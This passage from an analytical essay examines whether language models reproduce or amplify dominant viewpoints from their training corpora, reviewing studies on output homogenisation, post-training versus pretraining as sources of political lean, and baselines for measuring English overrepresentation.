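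"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses Black Lives Matter as its main example. A study of Wikipedia by Twyman and colleagues found that as the movement grew, editors covered shootings of Black people sooner and more fully. Editors also created and updated articles about earlier shootings, which linked separate incidents into one story. A model trained on Wikipedia before these changes would have learned from less complete coverage in which the shootings looked unconnected.

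Bender and colleagues add that some movements never make it into the training text. News outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests and cover violent ones, so a model may learn about a movement mainly from coverage of its violent protests. Even when new ways of talking do get into the corpus, a much larger amount of older text may outweigh them.

The study of Wikipedia measured how articles changed. Bender and colleagues inferred the effect on models, but they did not test any from before and after the movement. They also thought the cost of training would probably stop even large companies from fully retraining their models often enough to keep up. That premise is now outdated, because developers release new models several times a year and many chatbots can search the web for recent text.

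The concern that old text outweighs new text has held up better. In 2013 the Associated Press told its journalists to stop calling people "illegal immigrants". A model trained on several decades of news will still encounter the phrase very often. It may also learn that the phrase belongs to older articles, since the date of a text helps predict its wording. In that case, a chatbot's wording would depend largely on which period it imitates by default.

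Value-lock can work against movements of any political leaning, although Bender and colleagues describe it as a threat to inclusive language. A model whose training ended in 2020 would keep reproducing the norms of 2020 just as consistently if a later conservative movement challenged them.

### Whether size is the problem

Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli computer scientist who had read an early draft, published *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* in January 2021, some weeks before the conference. Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the paper's content but argued that none of its concerns is really about model size. A small model trained on bad text will repeat what it learned too. He worried that readers would conclude that small models are safe. He also accused the paper of presenting one-sided political views as if they were undisputed.

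Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's two first authors, replied on social media that they counted the size of the training data as part of the size of the model. Goldberg answered that this didn't help, because the paper shows that a large dataset can still lack diversity, which doesn't justify preferring a small one. If developers could collect a large amount of high-quality text, he saw no reason to expect it to be worse than a small amount.

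Goldberg is right about the composition of the corpus. A random tenth of a skewed corpus has about the same skew as the whole. A bigger crawl might even reduce the skew by including obscure blogs that a smaller one misses, such as those about age discrimination.

But Bender and colleagues do link size to harm, through what they call documentation debt. A developer who collects text without documenting it may end up with too much to document afterwards. People harmed by a bias in the model then have no way to trace it, and nobody can be held to account. Bender and colleagues recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. They also want developers to choose what to include, instead of taking everything and trying to filter out the worst. As a model, they cite movements to decolonise education, which turned to oral histories because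 colonial views are overrepresented in the written record.

A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay added that large models need expensive hardware, so fewer people can study them for bias. Like documentation debt, this makes a skew harder to find and correct in larger models, but it doesn't contradict Goldberg's point about what causes the skew.

Experience since then suggests that secrecy has been at least as much of an obstacle as size. C4 is about as large as any dataset that Bender and colleagues list, yet Zuckerman could find his own blog's rank in it because it is public. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, so nobody outside the company could have done the same with it, even if it had been a tenth of the size.

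Bender has since given size a different role, arguing in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the massive scale of the data gives these systems a "false veneer of objectivity". People assume that a system trained on so much text has more knowledge than any person could have, and a viewpoint that doesn't belong to anyone in particular. Goldberg's objection doesn't apply to this argument, which is about how people react to models. The argument is also close to what Marx and Engels said about historians who detach ideas from the people who held them.

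The 2026 encyclopedia article repeats the 2021 paper's claim about hegemony in a stronger form. Bender writes that AI systems reproduce the "hegemonic worldview predominant in the training data", and that this gives power to anyone who benefits from existing power structures and to the companies that control the data and the computers. "Predominant" goes further than the paper's "overrepresented". An opinion held by 1% of the population that takes up 3% of a corpus is overrepresented but far from predominant. White supremacist views could be overrepresented in the training data but are hardly predominant, while the assumption behind "tantrum" might be both.

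Bender supports this claim by citing the 2021 paper and Birhane and colleagues' study of the values expressed in machine learning research. That study examined research papers, so it can't provide the missing count of what is in the training data.

### How a model could enlarge a majority

The 2021 paper cites some evidence that models absorb what is in their training text. Hutchinson and colleagues found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction come up disproportionately often in texts about mental illness, and that BERT associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words. The evidence for amplification is thinner. Bender and colleagues "foresee" models reproducing and even amplifying the biases in their input. They cite Gehman and colleagues, who showed that models can produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts, but this does not show that the output is more toxic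 than the training text.

There is nothing mysterious about how it could happen. Take the earlier corpus again, and call the continuation that blames poor people's choices A, with a probability of 0.7, and the one that cites low wages B, with 0.3. The program that picks the continuations has a setting called the temperature, $T$, which controls how strongly it prefers likely ones:

$$p_T(A) = \frac{p(A)^{1/T}}{p(A)^{1/T} + p(B)^{1/T}}$$

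The same model produces different shares of A and B depending on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, so the output is 70% A and 30% B. At 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities, giving 0.49 and 0.09, so A makes up $0.49/0.58$, or about 84.5%, of the output and B about 15.5%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the likelier answer more and more often, and A's share approaches 100%.

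Bender and colleagues also worried about such output ending up in later corpora. If output that is 84.5% A makes up a fifth of the next corpus, and the rest is still 70% A, the new share is

$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.845 \approx 0.729$$

so A has risen from 70% to about 72.9%. What happens after that depends on the people who write the other four fifths. They may go on writing A 70% of the time. Or they may pick up the models' habits, so that their writing has the same proportions as the last corpus.

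| Corpus | Share of A if people's writing stays at 70% | Share of A if people's writing matches the last corpus |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Second | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Third | 73.6% | 75.9% |
| Fourth | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| Tenth | 73.8% | 92.6% |

In the first case, recycling adds less than four percentage points and then stops. In the second, A eventually takes over completely. The danger therefore depends less on the models' output accumulating than on whether people start to write like the models, and researchers can find that out only by studying people.

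The example is highly simplified. It allows only two answers, and the figure of one fifth is invented. It also assumes that the model fits its corpus perfectly, that it has had no further training, and that filters are as likely to keep model output as human writing.

The formula also assumes that A and B are single items, but a real model generates text word by word, and people can express a view in many ways. Suppose that those who say A use ten different wordings, each starting with a different word and each making up 7% of the passages, while everyone who says B uses the same stock phrase. A temperature of 0.5 squares the share of each wording separately, so the ten wordings of A have a combined weight of $10 \times 0.0049 = 0.049$, compared with 0.09 for B. A falls to about 35% of the output, although it appears in 70% of the passages. A program that always picks the most likely word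 would produce only B.

Models therefore amplify the most common wording, which does not necessarily express the most common view. A critic might say that this favours a ruling group with press officers, whose phrases newspapers repeat word for word, but it would equally favour a protest movement with a good slogan.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, measured amplification directly, though in images rather than text. In the training images of cooking, the cook was a man 33% of the time. The model trained on those images labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of new cooking images. A similar test for viewpoints in text would need an open corpus, a model trained only on that corpus, and a count of how often the same opinion appears in the corpus and in the model's output.

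### Evidence that output has narrowed

Most of the recent evidence compares model output with something other than the corpus. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared model outputs with one another. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations between users and a chatbot, gave them to more than 70 language models, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They set the temperature to 1 and used top-p sampling at 0.9, a common rule that keeps only the most likely words that together reach 90% of the probability. In the invented example, this rule would leave a 70/30 split unchanged but turn 95/5 into 100/0.

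To compare the responses, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists for unrelated texts score close to 0. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth, which is less surprising because Alibaba made both.

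Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without the right comparison. Pairs of responses to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they share neither a topic nor a format, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call this figure a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead took pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team had people answer the same requests, so nobody knows how alike 50 human answers would be.

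The two teams also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for one and reported two visible groups of responses, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 newer models and had another model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some responses offering several comparisons. In responses from 43 models that Jiang's team shared with them, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one metaphor dominates and many others are rare. They also tested 11 other topics and found that responses about time were among the least varied, so this topic makes the models look more uniform than they usually are.

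Even on the critics' figures, the models often compare time to a river. But they have amplified this metaphor only if they use it more often than people do. If nine in ten people who write a metaphor about time choose a river, the models have copied them faithfully. The comparison is ancient, and someone could count how often it appears in an open corpus. Until then, both studies are about uniformity, which is also different from hegemony, because comparing time to a river doesn't keep any group in power. The uniformity would matter for the critics' argument if it extended to answers about rent or wages, and 100 requests for things like mottos and product descriptions can't show whether it does.

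Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on each other's output. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more varied. Changing the prompt helps users who want a fresh metaphor, but does little for users who don't know other answers were possible.

Some of the studies reviewed in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* compare models with people, which helps show whose writing the models resemble. According to the review, Alvero and colleagues found that college application essays written by models disproportionately resemble those of affluent applicants and vary less among themselves. Because the comparison is with real applicants, the study shows that the output overrepresents some applicants' style. It doesn't show whether the models amplified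 a skew in their training text or copied one that was already there because the text contained so much writing by affluent people.

The review also cites Guo and colleagues, who found that diversity declines when models learn from text that other models produced. Of the studies discussed here, this comes closest to testing what happens when model output is recycled as training text. But the review presents it as evidence about the variety of language, and the finding doesn't show whether opinions narrow in the same way or whose would survive.

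An experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) bears more directly on dominance. They had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics from their own cultures, such as food, with and without AI suggestions. The review reports that the Indian participants' essays became more like the Americans' with the suggestions. Their essays lost distinctive local words and references to rituals and shared symbols, and became more generic or Western. The direction of the change is informative because the two groups' essays could instead have converged on a midpoint.

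This experiment compares people's writing with and without a tool, so it doesn't measure amplification against a corpus either. But a model that reproduced its corpus faithfully could have the same effect. Suppose that nine in ten English-language descriptions of a festive meal in some corpus are Western. A model that suggests Western details exactly nine times out of ten hasn't amplified the skew, yet an Indian writer who accepts its suggestions will usually end up describing a Western meal. The critics' position is stronger if it doesn't depend on amplification, since it then requires only a skewed corpus and writers who accept the model's suggestions.

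An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, also described in the review, tested whether writing with an AI assistant changes people's opinions as well as their text. When participants were asked for their opinions afterwards, their answers had moved towards the assistant's view. The researchers had deliberately slanted the assistant, however, so the result shows that a slanted model can influence its users, but not how slanted ordinary models are. The review found no long-term studies of people who rely on these tools, so it is not known whether Agarwal's Indian participants would write about food differently a year later with the suggestions switched off.

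## The reply that the skew comes from somewhere other than the corpus

A chatbot may have a slant that it didn't get from the web. Its example answers, raters or system prompt could each have added or removed a viewpoint. People who doubt the argument about the corpus disagree about where the slant comes from. Some blame post-training itself, and others blame the companies that decide what post-training is for. Still others think the base model already contained many viewpoints, and the developer picked one for the assistant rather than adding a new one.

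### Post-training as the source

A base model given "Should the city cap rents?" may continue with another question or a landlord's comment. Post-training uses example answers to teach it to reply in one voice to whoever is asking. These examples are therefore the model's most direct training in how to respond to a question about rents, and a few thousand of them could plausibly outweigh a much larger number of web pages on the subject.

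*Value Drifts* (2025) supports part of this. The researchers put Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of several sizes through common kinds of post-training and tracked when the values in their answers changed. Training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) generally settled those values, and training on comparisons between answers (preference optimisation) rarely changed them afterwards. This suggests that the skew is more likely to come from whoever wrote the examples, who may have been people or older models, than from the raters. Using a preference dataset with controlled values, the researchers also found that different training algorithms led to different values even when the data stayed the same, so an engineer who chooses an algorithm for its speed may unintentionally change the model's values.

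This is good evidence that post-training matters, but post-training can settle a model on values it was already leaning toward because of the corpus. To separate the effects of post-training from those of the corpus, researchers also have to examine the base model.

### Owners and markets

Companies pay for post-training to make a product they can sell. A bank won't buy a chatbot that insults its customers or urges them to stop paying their mortgages. In *Autocompleting inequality* (2025), Mike Zajko studies the documents that developers publish about their models and describes fine-tuning as a way of ordering society. Models learn cultural dispositions from their training text, developers contain and redirect these in the name of safety, and users then challenge the guardrails. This process preserves some social hierarchies and changes or flattens others. Zajko argues that commercial values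 matter most in it.

He does not deny that the corpus carries inequality. The commercial explanation adds a reason why post-training would remove some of it and leave the rest. Slurs lose customers, so a company has good reason to train them out. Few people will complain about a way of talking about rent that seems ordinary to nearly everyone, so the company has no reason to spend money changing it. If that is right, post-training would remove the offensive views and leave the hegemonic ones, a result that neither Bender nor the people who think she has been answered would welcome.

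In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) goes further and argues from class interest. He writes that nearly all the organisations that train large models are for-profit, so they have an incentive to steer the models towards the capitalist side. He explains the apparent neutrality of chatbots with Marx's idea that a ruling class's outlook passes for objective truth. He concedes that this doesn't explain conflicts over gender very well. He also allows that the bias may come from raw training text instead of deliberate alignment, so his position overlaps with the view that the skew comes from the corpus.

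His experiments are small. In one, he trained GPT-2 further on Trotskyist writing and measured the distances between words in the model's internal representation. "Communism" and "authoritarianism" moved apart, from 1,523 to 5,345 on his scale, while "fascism" and "capitalism" moved closer, from 2,199 to 385. He says he cherry-picked the words. The result shows that training on Trotskyist writing can change a small model's associations, but not that OpenAI or Google has pushed its models the other way. And since he used plain text, with no ratings or example answers, the result is if anything evidence that the corpus strongly influences a model.

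Better evidence that the maker matters comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They asked 19 models about 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in whichever of six languages each model supported. A model first had to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, with no hint that the question was political. In a new conversation, the researchers showed the same model its own description and asked how positively the writer seemed to feel about that person, on a five-point scale. (For Claude's description of Snowden, the answer was "neutral".)

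American models questioned in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models questioned in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes than xAI's Grok was, and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini.

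The comparison between American and Chinese models changes both the maker and the language, but Buyl and colleagues also looked at the two factors separately and found that each made a difference. The same model gave different assessments in different languages. Models from different regions also differed on average across languages, which the researchers take as a sign that developers' design choices matter as well as the text available in each language.

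The researchers, however, include the selection of training text in "design choices". In this study, a Chinese company that crawled a lot of state media could look the same as one that wrote party-approved example answers. China has also required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so the ideology may be the government's more than the company's. The researchers say they did not aim to identify causes because most companies disclose too little. The title of their paper is therefore compatible with the argument about the corpus, if choosing the corpus counts as something creators do.

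### One voice among many

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare models to writing, libraries and markets, which let people use what others have found out. They think it is a mistake to treat a model as an agent with opinions. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's output. They see the chatbot as a fictional character, like Hercules or Peter Rabbit, through which people use what those applicants and workers contributed.

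On this view, a base model has about as much of a worldview as a library does, and the slant appears when a developer chooses one character to do the talking. A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Let $k$ stand for a kind of writer and $A$, as before, for blaming poor people's choices. The share of $A$ in the base model's output is

$$p(A)=\sum_k p(k)\,p(A\mid k)$$

Suppose that columnists wrote three quarters of the passages about poverty in a corpus and give explanation A 90% of the time, while social scientists wrote the rest and give it 10% of the time. Then $p(A)$ is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, as in the earlier invented corpus. Now a developer trains the model to write in a careful, qualified style, using examples about tax forms and recipes. If the style makes the model write like a social scientist, A falls from 70% to 10%, and the assistant's usual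 answer reverses even though none of the examples were about poverty.

This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to have intended anything, and it allows for an assistant that leans the opposite way from its corpus. It is also fairly hopeful, since Farrell and colleagues suggest that people could design systems to draw out the variety of perspectives in models, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate. But they also say that models tend to be least accurate about whatever was rare in their training data. And no prompt can draw out the views of people whose words never reached the corpus, such as the leaders of Gramsci's undocumented revolts. The explanation is a much better reply to the charge that a model has one outlook than to the charge that the record left people out.

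### Before and after post-training

If post-training or the choice of a character causes the skew, a base model and the assistant made from it should differ. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using questions from American opinion polls. They found that models trained with human feedback had moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave political tests to chatbots and base models. Most of the chatbots came out left of centre, while the base models averaged close to the centre. Rozado also showed that a modest amount of extra training could move a model to the left or the right.

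A base model can score close to the centre because it doesn't follow the question, so both studies are weaker evidence than they seemed that the skew comes from somewhere other than the corpus. Rozado warned that his base models often gave incoherent answers. A program that always chooses the first option will look moderate if the tester keeps shuffling the options. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which did shuffle them, notes that such strategies produce scores near the middle of the political map, so such a score mainly indicates that there is little political signal to recover.

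The same problem makes post-training look more powerful than it is. Let $v$ be a model's lean when it does respond to the content of a question, from −1 to 1, and let $q$ be the share of questions for which it does so. If its other answers are random, they cancel out, and the measured lean is

$$m = qv$$

Suppose a base model has a lean of 0.6 but follows 30% of the questions, so it scores 0.18. If post-training teaches it to follow all of them without changing its opinions, it will score 0.6, and a researcher who compares the two scores will report that post-training more than tripled the lean.

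A comparison should therefore look first at the direction of a model's answers across many issues and then at their strength, because random answers can obscure the direction but don't, on average, reverse it. It should also look at the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did both. They sampled documents from the training data of three open models and had two language models sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Separately, they estimated whether the documents supported or opposed each of eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration.

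To find the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties. One statement was that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. A change of wording can flip a model's answer, so the researchers sensibly wrote each statement in six ways and combined these with 12 sets of instructions. They collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement.

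Only one of the three models, OLMo 3, has public data for every stage the researchers compared.

| Data for OLMo 3 | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left per right | Correlation with the stances of the model at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Later pretraining on filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
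| Preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished model on all eight policies, although two of its stances were too weak to distinguish from zero. So post-training can't be the only source of the lean, though it may well have strengthened it. The supervised fine-tuning data had less political content than the pretraining data, but that content was much more lopsided, and its stance was significantly stronger on five of the eight policies. We can't tell from the study how much of the difference between the models comes from the fine-tuning data and how much from $q$.

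The ratios are rough and probably understate the left's share. When the researchers tested their classifiers on news articles that people had labelled, they found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The Pile, which is older than ChatGPT, also had 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. This is evidence against the explanation that web text leans left only because chatbots wrote some of it, which would bring the effects of post-training into the corpus.

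The correlations prove less than they seem to. They rest on eight policies, and the pretraining corpora resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. If a model $M$ correlates with its own corpus $A$, and $A$ correlates with another corpus $B$, then $M$ has to correlate with $B$ as well:

$$r_{MB} \ge r_{MA}\,r_{AB} - \sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

If the model's correlation with one corpus is 0.92 and the two corpora's correlation with each other is 0.96, then $r_{MB}$, the model's correlation with the other corpus, is at least 0.77. OLMo 3 would therefore correlate strongly with a corpus it had never seen. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish causes, and experiments that change the training text are a better way to look for them. Their most secure finding is that a model leaned the same way as the web before anyone trained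 it to be an assistant.

### What a forced choice can produce

Most studies of this kind make a model agree or disagree with statements, such as those in the Political Compass, a popular online test that places people on an economic and a social scale. Paul Röttger and colleagues questioned the practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely, and that paraphrasing a statement could change the answer. Answers that change with the wording are weak evidence that a model holds a political opinion.

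In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) suspects that the left lean of chatbots is partly a product of the test format. If a model must agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more, it can't say that there are arguments on both sides. Tam therefore gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

The base model's completions were partisan, but they didn't always favor the same side. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". Given the name of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it wrote in the Foundation's voice. The post-trained model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and gave arguments for and against, and it described the Heritage Foundation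 as an outsider would. The two versions gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

Tam also scored the models' internal states with a program she had trained to tell Republican from Democratic tweets. After post-training, the scores varied less than a third as much across prompts. But she had trained the program on the post-trained model, so she warns that the base model's scores have no clear left or right meaning. The completions are easier to interpret, and they fit the idea that a base model can write from many viewpoints and post-training makes one of them dominant. But it isn't surprising that text about the Heritage Foundation resembles the foundation's own writing, and the completions all come from a single model.

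Her explanation can't cover all the evidence for a left lean, because the lean also appears without a questionnaire. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play roles in 20 multi-turn scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). All except Grok scored between 19 and 39, and their scores hardly changed as the scenarios went on.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, tested models in a way closer to ordinary use. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians from the governing and opposition camps of 23 countries, and had nine models respond to each in seven ways, including a reply to the politician and a comment for other readers. Most of the models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians and oppose those of Russia's ruling party. The researchers dropped any post on which a model supported the politician in one format and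 opposed him in another. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but the results describe the models only where they were consistent.

A chatbot can therefore give a balanced list when someone asks about abortion and still take a side when it plays a mayor or answers a politician. Neither behaviour is more real than the other. Tam is right that a forced choice gives us little evidence of how a model behaves in a conversation where nobody forces one. But people often force models to choose. A company that uses a model to sort job applications into two piles can't use a reply that there are various perspectives, and neither can a user who needs a letter to her landlord.

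### Whether post-training escapes the corpus

Critics of the corpus reply that post-training comes from the same culture that produced the web. The people who write example answers learned what a good answer sounds like from schools, newspapers and offices, institutions that Gramsci thought organised consent. Companies have often hired raters in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, but those raters follow the company's instructions. The data for OLMo 3 fit this reply. Its fine-tuning examples lean the same way as the web, but more strongly, contrary to what someone would predict if they expected post-training to correct the corpus.

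The critics can say something similar about the choice of a character. In the invented example, the developer trained the model to write carefully, and this changed the view of poverty in its answers. But the corpus determined which view came with careful writing, because social scientists had written its careful passages.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) offers more direct evidence. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during post-training, so that people don't have to rate every one. Developers usually make it by training an existing language model on people's comparisons of answers. The paper found that reward models built on Llama differed systematically in their values from those built on Gemma, Google's open model, and traced the differences to the base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward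 models on both, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. So a reward model's values come partly from pretraining, even though it is supposed to stand in for human judgement.

This counts against the idea that models have no values before post-training. It gives less support to the claim that all models learn one hegemonic worldview, since Llama and Gemma came out of pretraining with different values. Critics who make that claim would have to show that the similarities between the two models matter more than the differences.

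If models from competing firms made the same errors, that would be one sign of a shared source. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, Fukui's reported error rates would predict about five or six such questions. Some of the excess would arise even without a shared source, because obscure questions are hard for every model.

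All four models made the same mistake of describing Thaana (the script of the Maldives) and the traditional Mongolian script as religious, when Fukui's database lists both as not religious. He attributes this to the shared corpus, in which outsiders have written at length about the sacred uses of unfamiliar scripts and much less about their use for tax records. That is plausible, since raters at four companies are unlikely to have had views about Thaana.

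The study calls for considerable caution, however. It is a preprint by a single author, a psychiatrist, who tested the models against a database he had built himself and that Claude, one of those models, had helped code. The question about religion accounts for 75 of the 172 shared errors, and Fukui admits that historians could reasonably disagree about the coding. When he left that question out, 97 shared errors remained, and the models' errors still followed similar patterns. Most importantly, the study tested facts about scripts such as Thaana, which the four companies have no reason to train their models to treat differently. They may have strong reasons to do so with political topics such as Taiwan, so agreement about scripts doesn't predict agreement about those.

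The critics' answer also weakens the case for spending money on better corpora, which Bender and colleagues recommended. If the corpus, the example answers and the instructions all carry the same common sense because the same society produced them, replacing the corpus alone might change very little. The argument would then be about who has the power to write and to hire writers, which would have suited Marx and Engels.

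### What each explanation predicts

If post-training puts the viewpoint in, base models should lack it. This prediction has been tested the most directly, and it failed for OLMo 3. The base version of Falcon 2, another open model in the study by Ceron and colleagues, also leaned the same way, while the third, Pythia, gave too many invalid answers to tell. A more modest claim, that post-training strengthens or redirects a lean, is still plausible, and *Value Drifts* supports it. A further test would be to give several base models identical post-training. If post-training is the main influence on their opinions, the resulting assistants should nearly agree. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma did not converge in this way, but assistants may not behave like reward models.

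If ownership explains the skew, post-training should move a model towards its owner's interests where these conflict with views common on the web. Differences between models from different countries aren't enough to show this, since different corpora would also produce them. Copyright would make a good test, because many writers have complained online about AI companies using their work without payment, and the companies would like the law to allow it. If post-training moved a company's model towards the company's position on copyright but didn't change its answers on gun control, it would be hard to attribute the shift to the raters' general outlook. None of the studies described here looked for such a shift.

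Kronlund-Drouault's class version makes a bolder prediction, that models will side with capital. OLMo 3 favoured a larger welfare state and opposed free-market economic policy at every stage. But OLMo 3 comes from a non-profit institute, Pythia from a non-profit group and Falcon from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. Models whose training text researchers can inspect tend to come from organisations without shareholders, so the profit explanation is hardest to check for the models it ought to apply to, those made by for-profit companies. A Marxist could add that a welfare state leaves private ownership of industry in place, so a model that favours one may still side with capital.

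If the assistant is one voice selected from many, a base model should argue for different things depending on how a text begins, and Tam's base model did. A model's answers should also change with the language of the question, as Buyl and colleagues found, although this may be because developers post-train a model differently in different languages. The more surprising prediction is that a change of style alone will change a model's opinions, and the studies described here did not isolate the effect of style. To test it, someone could train two copies of an open base model on the same answers about recipes and tax forms, with one set written like a civil servant and the other like a tabloid columnist, and then ask both copies why people are poor.

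## The reply that no neutral corpus exists

To say how far a corpus overrepresents a group or a view, one can divide that group's or view's share of the corpus by its share of the baseline. This gives a representation ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{share in the corpus}}{\text{share in the baseline}}$$

An R above 1 means overrepresentation, and below 1 means underrepresentation. The critics have mostly argued about the numerator. The reply is about the denominator, the baseline, which someone has to choose by deciding whose words ought to count and how much. A corpus can match a baseline that somebody has argued for, but on this view it can't be neutral in itself.

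People who accept this argument draw opposite conclusions from it. Some say that nobody can measure a hegemonic skew, or that the critics have built their own politics into the baseline they use to measure it. Others say the critics were too mild, because the belief that a corpus or a chatbot could be neutral is part of how hegemony works.

### English on five baselines

Languages are easier to count than opinions. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that English accounts for 42% of the pages in Common Crawl and about 18% of the world's speakers, which makes R about 2.3. The 18% includes people who learned English as a second language. There are roughly 390 million native speakers, according to Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages. They make up a little under 5% of the world's population, and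 using only them as the baseline raises R to almost 9.

Native speakers are a sensible baseline for someone who sees text as the product of a culture, while all speakers make more sense for someone asking who could have written it. A Nigerian engineer who blogs in English is probably not a native speaker, but his blog is part of the 42% either way.

One could also count only people who are online, since nobody else can post on the web. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) puts English at 25.9% of internet users, which makes R 1.6, and attributes the figure to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The 25.9% figure was already circulating in 2020, so it may be out of date.

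Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2026), sets a baseline for the archive in *Q2 2026 Update*, writing that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". Whether it meets that baseline depends on which measurement of the web is used. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 20% of all web pages are in English, while W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites.

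| Baseline | English share of the baseline | R for English in Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 4.8% | 8.8 |
| All speakers | 18% | 2.3 |
| Web pages, from OBDILCI | 20% | 2.1 |
| Internet users | 25.9% | 1.6 |
| Websites, from W3Techs | 49.5% | 0.85 |

So English is either overrepresented almost ninefold or slightly underrepresented, in the same archive.

The two estimates of the web differ partly because they count multilingual sites differently. A company that publishes in English and six other languages can count as one English website or as seven language versions, only one of them English. By OBDILCI's figures, about a third of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with seven languages on average. Common Crawl uses a program to label each page by its main language, so the count of pages is the fairer comparison, and the 0.85 is the weakest figure in the table.

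The natural baseline for a claim about the written record is all published text, but nobody seems to have counted that by language. If more than 42% of it were in English, Common Crawl would underrepresent English. Common Crawl does underrepresent English compared with the large databases of scientific journals, where nearly everything is in English.

Many writers call English overrepresented without saying relative to what. Common Crawl does this when it describes a project it launched in 2024, in which speakers of other languages submit web addresses, as addressing "the overrepresentation of English-language content". *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (San Martín and Trekker, 2026) does the same. Skrenta's update mentions efforts to improve the representation of overlooked languages. That is a worthy aim, but it conflicts with the aim of matching the open web,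 which contains very little Javanese.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* does state its baseline. It scores each language's strength offline and its presence online, and treats a lower online score as a sign of injustice. The offline score is based on the number of native speakers and how reliably people pass the language on. Most Swahili speakers learned it as a second language, so Swahili looks less neglected than it would if the score counted all its speakers. Both scores are also relative to those of other languages, so doubling the amount of text in every language wouldn't change the results. We therefore can't use them to work out how much Javanese text would be enough.

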